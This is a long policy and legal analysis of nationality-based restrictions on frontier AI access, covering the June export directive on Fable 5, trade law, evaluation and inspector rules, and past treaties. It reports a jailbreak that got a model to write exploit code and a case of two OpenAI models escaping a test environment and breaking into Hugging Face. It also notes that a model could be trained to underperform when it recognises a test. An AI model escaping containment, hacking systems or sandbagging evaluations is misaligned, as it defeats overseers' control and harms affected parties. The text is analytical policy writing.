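Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should block. They disagree about how much blocked material it made available.

According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model found some vulnerabilities, which Anthropic described as minor and already known, and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product in a dispute about that product. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's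 invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any ordinary defender would ask.

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had not taken the problem seriously enough. Fox Business reports that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, but Anthropic denies this. A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything. An official told Axios that rival models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), describes concern about military intelligence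 users in China and Russia.

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter or its evidence when it acted, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account. Critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government applied export controls to one disfavoured firm with no published criteria, after a quarrel that began in February over Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The official's explanation to Axios does offer a neutral criterion, the model's level of ability. By 26 June OpenAI had also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, which suggests that the concern went beyond one company.

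### Deemed exports

American law already treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, even in conversation, as an export to that person's country. This is called a "deemed export". If a company would need a licence to send controlled design files to India, it also needs one before showing them to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Oregon. The rule also applies abroad, so a Dutch company that shows controlled American technology to the same engineer in Eindhoven makes a "deemed reexport".

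Officials go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Permanent residents of the United States and people with refugee status there do not count as foreign persons. Anthropic described the June directive as covering any "foreign national", while Mayer Brown wrote "foreign person". The ban would apply to a green card holder under the first term but not the second.

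Employers can usually comply with a deemed-export rule because they know who works for them, though they make mistakes. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over its requiring unnecessary documents from lawful permanent residents during export checks. BIS left deemed exports out of the licence requirements it created for advanced chips in 2022. The June directive was therefore stricter about foreigners in California using Fable 5 than those requirements were about them designing the chips it runs on.

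To apply the doctrine to a model on a server, the government had to treat the model itself as controlled technology and remote use as a release of that technology. Mayer Brown calls both legal steps novel. Users of Fable 5 see its answers but never receive its weights or source code. Treating remote use as a release also departed from BIS's opinions since 2009 that remote use is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access.

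The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

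Exporters call this kind of letter an "is-informed" letter because it privately informs one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Companies that build products on a model would have had to check nationality too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns clients that a deemed export could occur when foreign staff use a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. If so, an Ohio hospital whose scheduling software passes requests to Fable 5 would need to know the citizenship of each nurse who uses it. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, argue that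 export rules suit "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" but fit poorly with a system that answers potentially anonymous users on demand.

### A weakness in safeguards and a citizenship test

The three questions for nationality-based rules give a clear result here. The harm is that someone gets past Fable 5's safeguards and uses it to break into computers, which can be described without naming a country. An American could do it as easily as anyone else, and the researchers who first did it worked for an American company. Foreign users could not clear themselves because the directive set no standard to meet.

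The government could reply that foreigners are more dangerous than Americans with the same tool because they are harder for American law to punish. The FBI can arrest a criminal in Ohio, but it can do little about an intelligence officer in Moscow. This is a good argument for excluding users in Russia. But Anthropic was already blocking adversary countries on its own, according to Axios, so the directive mainly cut off people in allied countries and foreigners living in the United States, whom American police can arrest.

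A better defence of the citizenship test is that it was fast. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone and turned to export law when the company did not. Export law let them act within hours, and it works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans. If officials wanted a recall, they may have used the citizenship test only because it was the legal tool available. Anthropic could not apply the test, so it withdrew the model from everyone anyway.

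Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, whatever the user's citizenship. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### ENISA's wait

The directive put allied governments under the same licence requirement as hostile ones. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been about to join Project Glasswing after Anthropic made the offer in late May, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access yet because the EU still had to set up a secure way of using the model. On 12 June, ENISA therefore lost access that it had been promised but had not begun to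 use.

After the controls ended, Mythos 5 was at first still available only to approved American organisations. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA received it about three months after the original offer, for defensive use only, and did not get the newer version 5.1. A source told Techzine that the British government's AI institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, did not get 5.1 either.

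The directive explains only part of the delay, since Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating the scope of access. But an agency that plans its defences around a tool needs to know that the tool will be available. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls such models a "game-changer" for defenders only on that condition. The European Commission and ENISA are now drafting a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, while other governments have responded in a wider range of ways.

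### What trade law offers a refused customer

The GATS covers a model that answers questions from abroad. It defines trade in services to include supply from one member's territory into another's. Under Article XXVIII, measures that affect trade include those, like the June directive, on the "purchase, payment or use of a service."

Articles II and XVII protect foreign services and suppliers, but the treaty gives no equivalent right to the service consumer, which it defines separately as any person who receives or uses a service.

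Commitments to open a market do not help foreign users either. Guidelines that WTO members adopted in 2001 for writing these commitments explain them from the importing side, so a state that commits itself on cross-border supply promises to let foreign suppliers reach its consumers, but not to let its own suppliers sell abroad. The GATS also has no general ban on export restrictions like the GATT's Article XI, on which China's best argument over chips depends. The United States therefore needs an exception to justify requiring a licence to ship a chip to Portugal, but usually needs none to stop the Portuguese from using a model.

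A foreign company that supplies services inside the United States has a stronger case. Suppose the US government refuses Mythos 5 to the New York subsidiary of a French security firm because its parent is French, while the subsidiary's American competitors have the model. The subsidiary counts as a French supplier, and the United States has made broad commitments on computer services, so France could complain that the refusal worsens its firm's conditions of competition. The United States would invoke the security exception.

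Drafters could adapt the GATS annex on telecommunications for AI models. It requires members to give foreign service suppliers access to public networks on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms when they need it to supply a service that the member has agreed to open. Its negotiators saw that a foreign bank could not use its right to sell banking services if the local telephone company would not connect it. A foreign consultancy without access to a frontier model may soon be in a similar position, though a model, unlike a telephone line, could help someone write an attack on a power grid.

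### Sorting users

Governments and AI companies sort users by citizenship, location, ownership, or a record of their identity and intended use. The table compares what each test requires.

| Test | What the provider must verify | Burden on privacy | Obvious way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | An identity document for every user, home citizens included | High, and it falls on everyone | A citizen misuses the model or lends an account |
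| Location | Network address, phone number, payment details | Low | The user routes traffic through another country |
| Ownership | Shareholders and ultimate parent of each business customer | Low for individuals, higher for companies | A front company, or staff with personal accounts |
| Purpose and record | Identity, employer, intended work and later use | High and continuing | Stolen credentials or a dishonest insider |

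A citizenship test places a heavy burden on the citizens it is meant to favour. To keep out foreigners, a provider has to make every American prove citizenship, and roughly half of Americans have no passport.

Location is the usual test for consumer products because the provider already has most of the information needed. This test stops casual users but not organised ones. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but in February 2026 it reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the models. The companies were collecting the answers to train their own models, and they hid their location by using services that relay traffic through other countries.

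Ownership tests are meant to cover companies that a location test misses. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would refuse service to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with head offices in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever the company operates. Its main reason was that such firms can be legally ordered to share data or help intelligence services. No government required this policy, but it affects a Chinese-owned design studio in Berlin the same way a state ban would.

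A company's ownership can also change while its work stays the same. Dragos, which protects industrial control systems and kept its preview access to Mythos in June, has agreed to be bought by Accenture. Accenture's head office is in Dublin, so Dragos would count as Irish under a strict headquarters test once the sale closed.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic vets by purpose, giving a model with fewer safeguards to selected organisations that defend software or infrastructure. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply for whole teams. Vetting is useful because a single request seldom reveals its purpose. A bank's engineer and a thief can both ask a model to find the flaws in a piece of code, so a classifier must block or allow both. If the provider knows who is asking, it can help the engineer.

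The drawback is that surveillance continues after approval. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that the policy has damaged customer goodwill. A foreign ministry or a law firm may not let a company in another country keep its data this way.

Vetting can also make access depend on nationality again, because it favours well-known organisations. A hospital in Nairobi has fewer ways to show a security record than a large bank in New York. The list of 26 June was openly restricted by nationality, and Anthropic confirmed that it consisted of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Those organisations may well have met a sensible standard, but a foreign power company that could meet the same standard had no way to be assessed.

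### Model weights and open release

All four tests depend on a provider that can refuse requests or close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without monitoring, and can often remove its safeguards through further training.

The United States created a separate export control for model weights, class 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and, according to JD Supra, required a licence for export anywhere in the world. Companies with head offices in the United States or its 18 favoured partners could use an exception. The control therefore depended first on the model's size and then on the recipient's nationality. The rule also gave cloud companies a warning sign to watch for, a customer based in certain places who wanted help training a model above the threshold. Without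 that, a foreign developer could have avoided the control by training the model on American machines and taking the weights home.

In November 2026, BIS removed 4E091 along with most of the rest of the rule, as Morrison Foerster notes. BIS had never enforced the class, so its removal changed nothing in practice for companies exporting weights. But foreign buyers and governments negotiating agreements could see from the published threshold which weights the United States considered dangerous. The power to send a company a private letter remains, and the June directive shows how far the Commerce Department thinks that power extends. Allies might reasonably prefer a bad published rule to a private letter, because they can at least argue against the rule.

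Class 4E091 never covered openly released weights, and American export controls generally do not apply to information that its owner has published. Some developers instead use licence terms to restrict who may use their models. Meta's Llama 4 licence denies people living in the European Union and companies based there the right to use its models that process images, and Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. These terms may deter companies with legal departments, but they cannot stop a download and are unlikely to deter criminals.

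A ban on foreign use of a closed model such as Fable 5 withholds only the abilities that foreigners cannot get from open models. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and in Anthropic's tests Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that had led to the shutdown.

A government can effectively control open weights only before they are published, and its decision applies to everyone at once. An agreement could therefore regulate open release based on what a model can do, without naming any country. The burden would still fall unevenly, because many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and people in countries that American companies do not serve have the fewest alternatives to open models. A treaty that restricted open release but let each country decide who may use its closed models would deprive those people of open models without guaranteeing them access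 to closed ones.

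## Who is evaluated, and by whom

A treaty that regulated the open release of models based on what they can do would need evaluators to test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a network. Nationality can affect whose models evaluators must test, whose results a government accepts, and who may join the testing team or read its findings.

### Whose models need testing

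The closest trade rules are in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT). Article 2.1 requires both national treatment and most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment in technical regulations, which are mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or on how companies make it. Article 5 extends the two duties to conformity assessment, the tests and inspections by which a government checks that products comply. A government must take foreign applications in the same order as domestic ones, charge comparable fees and protect foreign suppliers' confidential information equally well. It may not make the procedure stricter than necessary to be confident that the product complies.

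The agreement does not cover services, and an AI model can look like either a good or a service. A robot with a model inside it is a good. A model that answers questions from a server abroad looks much more like a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a law journal article, argues that classifying generative AI as goods in general is untenable. Downloaded weights are the hardest to classify, because the same file on a disk would pass through customs as a good.

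WTO members have not settled whether AI systems count as products or services. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in 2021 (Locks, 2023), so its officials evidently thought that at least part of the act might count as product regulation. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the act's bans on certain AI systems could conflict with each agreement. The classification matters to foreign developers because the TBT nondiscrimination duty covers all products, while GATS national treatment covers only sectors in which a member has made commitments. An AI agreement could avoid the problem by applying its own nondiscrimination duty to models regardless of how developers supply them.

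An AI safety agreement could borrow the test from US – Clove Cigarettes (2012), which tribunals use for products. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours that appeal to young smokers but exempted menthol. The law named no country, but virtually all imported clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while American companies made most of the menthol ones.

The WTO Appellate Body asked whether clove and menthol cigarettes compete, and whether the ban worsened the conditions of competition for Indonesian clove cigarettes. It answered yes to both, but that alone did not make the ban unlawful, because every technical regulation puts some products at a disadvantage. It also had to ask whether the harm to imports stemmed "exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". To decide this, a panel examines how a government designed and applied the rule, and in particular whether the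 rule is even-handed. A rule that names nationality in its wording cannot be justified this way.

The ban was uneven because it aimed to reduce smoking among the young but exempted menthol, which masks the harshness of tobacco just as clove does. The United States argued that a menthol ban would put millions of smokers into withdrawal and create a black market. The Appellate Body replied that the addictive ingredient is nicotine, which those smokers could still get from ordinary cigarettes. It added that the United States could ban clove cigarettes if it did so consistently with the agreement. The two governments then settled while negotiating remedies (Tobacco Control Laws, *Indonesia v. United States*), and the menthol exemption stayed in the law.

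The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a country requires safety tests for models with open weights but not for closed models that are equally good at writing attack code. Its own companies mostly sell closed models, and most of the open ones come from China. The distinction might well be legitimate, because nobody can recall published weights. If the country then exempted one domestic company's open model because local firms depended on it, that exemption would be unrelated to the rule's aim and would fail for the same reason as the menthol exemption.

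Compute thresholds can also hide a preference for one country's developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would begin oversight at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations of training compute. A government whose largest domestic model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations would benefit from the highest threshold, which would exempt that model. Its trading partners could fairly ask for a justification that did not depend on the model's size.

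### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act is the main working example of rules that apply regardless of a developer's nationality. According to the law firm Cooley, it covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must document their models and adopt a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source developers. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The French company Mistral and the American company OpenAI face the same threshold.

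These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due to begin that month, but EU legislators postponed many of them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

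One duty does depend on where the provider is. Under Article 54, a provider established outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and deals with the AI Office. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm sells representative services, reads those requests as showing that the office expects foreign providers to have already appointed a representative.

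The EU's requirement that foreign AI companies appoint a representative in the EU discriminates in form, since Mistral needs none. In the clove cigarette case, the WTO Appellate Body repeated its view from an earlier beef dispute that a formal difference in treatment is "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for a breach, which depends instead on the effect on competition. The cost is negligible for OpenAI, but it could lead a small foreign company with a narrow margin not to offer its model in Europe. The requirement is practical and implies no distrust of foreigners, since EU officials need someone within their jurisdiction to answer questions and receive legal papers. Brazil can ask a French patent applicant for a local agent on the same grounds. Under an AI agreement, the regulator in a company's home state could do this job, and the agreement's members could then drop the requirement for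 one another's companies.

A bigger weakness is that the act may not cover models before release. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that it was unclear whether the act applied, because it generally exempts testing before release. Stan, however, describes the Commission's powers as covering evaluation before release, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even a model a company never releases may fall under the act. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

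If the narrower reading is right, a law that applies to the market reaches foreign developers only when they start selling. Until then, their home state decides whether anyone tests their models, even though an accident could harm people anywhere. The AI Office is also short-staffed, with only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, so it has a strong interest in using tests that others have done.

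### Whose tests count

Governments can avoid this duplicated work through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the others' test results. If a company releases six models a year in ten jurisdictions that all require a test, mutual recognition cuts its evaluations from 60 a year to six. It also means far fewer people have access to the company's unreleased models.

Recognition takes little work among a few institutes that already know each other's methods and staff. It takes more work as the group grows, because each pair has to establish trust separately. A group of *n* institutes has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten institutes have 45 and forty have 780. Founders therefore have a practical reason to keep the group small, whatever they think of the applicants.

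Developers outside the group are at a disadvantage. If Brazil is not a member, a Brazilian company whose own institute has tested its model thoroughly must pay for a second test in Tokyo or London and wait for the result, while a British competitor can start selling immediately. An agreement can make this worse by recognising only tests of members' own products. The EU and Switzerland's mutual recognition agreement originally had this restriction, but they later dropped it. If recognition depends instead on who did the testing, the Brazilian company can at least have its model tested once by a recognised institute and then sell throughout the group.

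Trade law mildly discourages countries from forming closed groups to recognise each other's tests and licences. Article 6 of the TBT agreement requires members to accept each other's test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are equivalent, and encourages them to negotiate when another member asks. Article VII of the GATS is firmer, requiring a member that recognises one country's licences or certificates for service suppliers to give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable arrangement. Neither article requires members to conclude an agreement. Under the EU's AI Act, a testing body from outside the EU can certify high-risk systems only if its home country has an agreement with the EU, so even a competent laboratory cannot qualify without one.

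Countries have no system yet for recognizing each other's AI evaluations, but a likely core for one exists. Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. No member has to accept another's results. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable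 and drawing out a model's full abilities.

China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Its counterpart to those institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in early 2025, after the network had formed, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). CnAISDA is a coalition with its hub at Tsinghua University. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names two of its members, the laboratory SHLAB and the institute CAICT, as bodies that evaluate AI systems. A foreign government that wanted to recognise Chinese tests would therefore have to decide which of these bodies to recognise.

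China has meanwhile been building separate arrangements. Chinese authorities have begun a state-led safety benchmark, according to Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue on evaluation and standards in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The same month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Caixin Global (2026). None of those five belongs to the evaluation network. If each group recognised only its own members' tests, developers would need two sets of approvals, and governments would argue over which to believe.

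But the division is not complete. Kazakhstan's president also signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), in which leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked that countries in all regions have access to trusted evaluation. The United States and China were not among its original signatories, nor among the nine governments that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in November, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the declaration. It commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to a public repository that could include testing protocols and tools.

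Some distrust of government testers is reasonable. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says that its AI centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without the company's help because the weights were public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the findings to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may have been sound, but a Chinese developer would not want to depend on the centre alone for a certificate, just as OpenAI would not want to depend on CAICT.

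### Accreditation open to any state

Laboratories that test toys or electrical equipment use accreditation to avoid the need for bilateral judgements. An accreditation body checks each laboratory against a common international standard, and accreditation bodies in more than 100 economies check one another. Forty laboratories need about forty assessments instead of 780 bilateral judgements, one for each pair, and a laboratory can qualify without an invitation from its competitors' governments.

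An accreditation body for AI evaluators would first have to test applicants' skill. It could give every applicant the same model, with hidden abilities planted by its trainers, and see which applicants found them. It would have to repeat the test every year or so, including for the founding institutes. It would also need rules on independence, covering money from developers and instructions from ministries that promote a national AI industry.

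Secrecy is a harder problem. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about evaluations, but would withhold data on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, partly so that developers cannot train on the test questions. New evaluators need that material to become competent. Unless the accreditation body lets them use it under supervision, only the institutes that wrote the tests will be able to pass an assessment. Evaluators in poorer countries also need computing power, which the Paris repository would not supply.

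The state of evaluation science also limits what accreditation can prove. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as immature because small changes to a prompt can significantly alter the results, and they quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. Accreditation can show that a laboratory in Nairobi gets the same result as one in London, but not that both used the right test. A treaty should therefore treat an accredited result as evidence that any member may examine, and let each government ask for more evidence, provided that it asks the same of its own companies.

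### The nationality of inspectors

Nuclear and chemical inspectorates have decades of experience deciding who may inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement, the director general proposes each inspector to the state by name, with the person's nationality and qualifications. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse and need not give reasons. If it refuses, the agency proposes someone else.

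Under a later protocol, which many states have adopted, a state is considered to have accepted an inspector unless it objects within three months of the agency's board approving the inspector. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. The inspectorate sends every member its list of inspectors, and a member accepts everyone it does not reject in writing within 30 days. A member can object to an inspector later, but the objection takes 30 days to have effect. The member also cannot remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of an inspection, which stops governments from using objections to delay a visit.

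Under the IAEA's standard agreement, if a state repeatedly refuses inspectors and this impedes inspections, the director general can refer the refusals to the agency's board. The chemical inspectorate has an equivalent procedure. The effect of refusals depends on how many good inspectors remain. In January 2007, Iran barred 38 IAEA inspectors after the Security Council imposed sanctions, and the agency said it still had enough. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several more, reportedly French and German nationals. Director General Rafael Grossi said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, including experts on uranium enrichment. The refusals weakened the inspections, although the agreement permitted each one. In June 2024, the board called on Iran to reverse its decision but imposed no penalty.

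Iraq shows why states want the right to refuse particular inspectors. In 1997 it expelled the American members of a UN weapons inspection team, accusing them of spying, and the UN withdrew almost all the others in protest. American newspapers later reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. When the Security Council sent inspectors back in 2002, it gave the inspectorates, not Iraq, the power to choose the teams. Such a rule is realistic only for a state under compulsion. An AI agreement that the United States and China joined voluntarily would need to let each refuse particular inspectors.

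An agreement that lets states refuse inspectors by nationality could limit the damage by requiring every state to keep a minimum number of accepted inspectors in each specialty. The number in each specialty matters more than the total because expertise may be concentrated in a few countries. If only 30 people in the world know how to test a model for a certain cyber ability, and 20 of them are American or British, a state that refuses those two nationalities excludes most of the experts without refusing many people.

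Restricting inspectors by nationality can also protect the inspected state and its accuser equally. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, bars nationals of both the state requesting an on-site inspection and the inspected state from the team. The rule suits accusations between rivals. It would be a handicap in AI, because if the United States requested an inspection in China, the team could not include anyone from the two countries with the most experience of frontier models.

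### When testing counts as an export

An evaluator who receives a model's weights has the whole product, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure uranium without taking any away. Even an evaluator who can only query a model without safeguards might learn how to attack a network. The developer's home state can treat either kind of access as a deemed export. Under a directive like the one the United States issued in June 2026, a British evaluator would need a licence just to use the model. The developer also faces an export problem in the other direction, because rivals of its government would write the tests, and hazardous test questions are themselves worth stealing.

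The simplest way for foreign evaluators to test a model is on the developer's premises and machines, so that no copy leaves the building. This reduces the risk of theft, but export controls may still apply, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export (a "deemed export") even inside the developer's country. The evaluators also have to trust that the model they test is the one customers will use.

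In mixed teams, nationals of the home state handle the weights, while their foreign colleagues help design the tests and read the results. The IAEA has similarly left weapon designs, notably those that Libya gave up in 2004, to experts from states that already had nuclear weapons. Sorting by nationality made sense there because it kept dangerous knowledge from spreading. In AI, it would make foreign members depend on home nationals for the part of the work where a government might want to hide something.

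Tests that reveal only the result avoid most of this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, could make such tests possible. The developer and the evaluator review and agree on a program that runs the evaluator's questions on the developer's model and shows each side only the final result. The board warns that current versions are unlikely to withstand every state's attempts to break in. It also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

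| Method | What foreign evaluators see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | The model's answers, and possibly its workings | The home state may still require an export licence |
| Mixed team | Test design and results | Home nationals control the sensitive steps |
| Result only | Pass or fail | Evaluators cannot investigate a surprising result |
| Neutral data centre | Whatever the parties agree | It takes years to build, and the developer must let the weights leave its own site |

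Pass-or-fail results can reveal a lot if the evaluator may repeat the test with different pass marks. Suppose a model's score can be any whole number from 0 to 1,023, and the evaluator chooses each pass mark after seeing the last result. Each result halves the range of possible scores, so ten tests find the exact score, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If an agreement is meant to reveal only whether a model crosses a danger threshold, it must fix the pass mark and the number of attempts in advance.

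However, fixed attempts weaken the test. Scholefield and colleagues report researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The first claim holds only if evaluators elicit the model's best performance, which usually requires reading its answers, changing the prompts and trying again. A developer could also submit a weaker version, or train the model to do badly when it recognises a test. Sealed tests therefore work best as a first screen. Models that pass would go on to testers with deeper access on the developer's premises. A random sample of those that fail should go too, so that developers cannot rely on a low score to avoid further testing.

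## How earlier treaties treated the states outside them

Evaluators and inspectors can work only in states that admit them. An AI agreement also needs rules for states that stay out but still want chips and models, a problem governments have dealt with in earlier agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons. The Kimberley Process, a certification scheme that began in 2003, tries to keep diamonds that fund rebel armies out of the legal trade.

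| Agreement | Whom it restricts | Test | Can an outsider escape by its conduct? | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | All states except five | Whether the state exploded a nuclear device before 1967 | No, though suppliers exempted India in 2008 | Neighbours under inspection, and a promise of peaceful technology |
| Montreal Protocol | Non-members | Membership, judged separately for each group of chemicals | Yes, if members find that it complies | Trade in the chemicals, and money for developing countries |
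| Chemical Weapons Convention | Non-members | Membership | Not for the more dangerous chemicals | Trade in listed chemicals, and help if attacked |
| Kimberley Process | Non-participants | Participation, which requires working controls | Only by joining | Access to the legal market in rough diamonds |

### Five states and a date

Article IX of the NPT (text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire the weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, which the five do not have to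 accept.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That deadline fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so although the definition is based on conduct, in practice it is a fixed list of five states. Changing it would take an amendment, which needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state.

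In return for the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and members undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible. Article V promises the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, at a price that excludes the cost of research. No state ever took up that offer. A drafter who promises outsiders "the benefits of AI" in general terms risks making another promise that no state uses.

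Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without recognised weapons only if the IAEA inspects the material involved. When the buyer was a non-member, suppliers long read this as covering only what they sold. A non-member that bought one reactor therefore had to open only that reactor to inspectors, while a member that bought one had to open its whole nuclear programme.

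In the 1970s some suppliers, including Canada and the United States, began selling reactors and fuel only to states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting governments, adopted the same rule in 1992. By then roughly 150 states had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the promise of exclusive access to reactors cannot explain why most of them joined.

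### India's refusal and its exemption

India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. Its governments objected that the treaty restrained states without nuclear weapons while letting states that had them build more. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, called the treaty's arrangement "nuclear apartheid". India also had a security motive, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. India might well have stayed out of even a treaty with fairer wording.

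In 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting governments began meeting the following year to agree on common conditions of sale, and these meetings became the suppliers' group.

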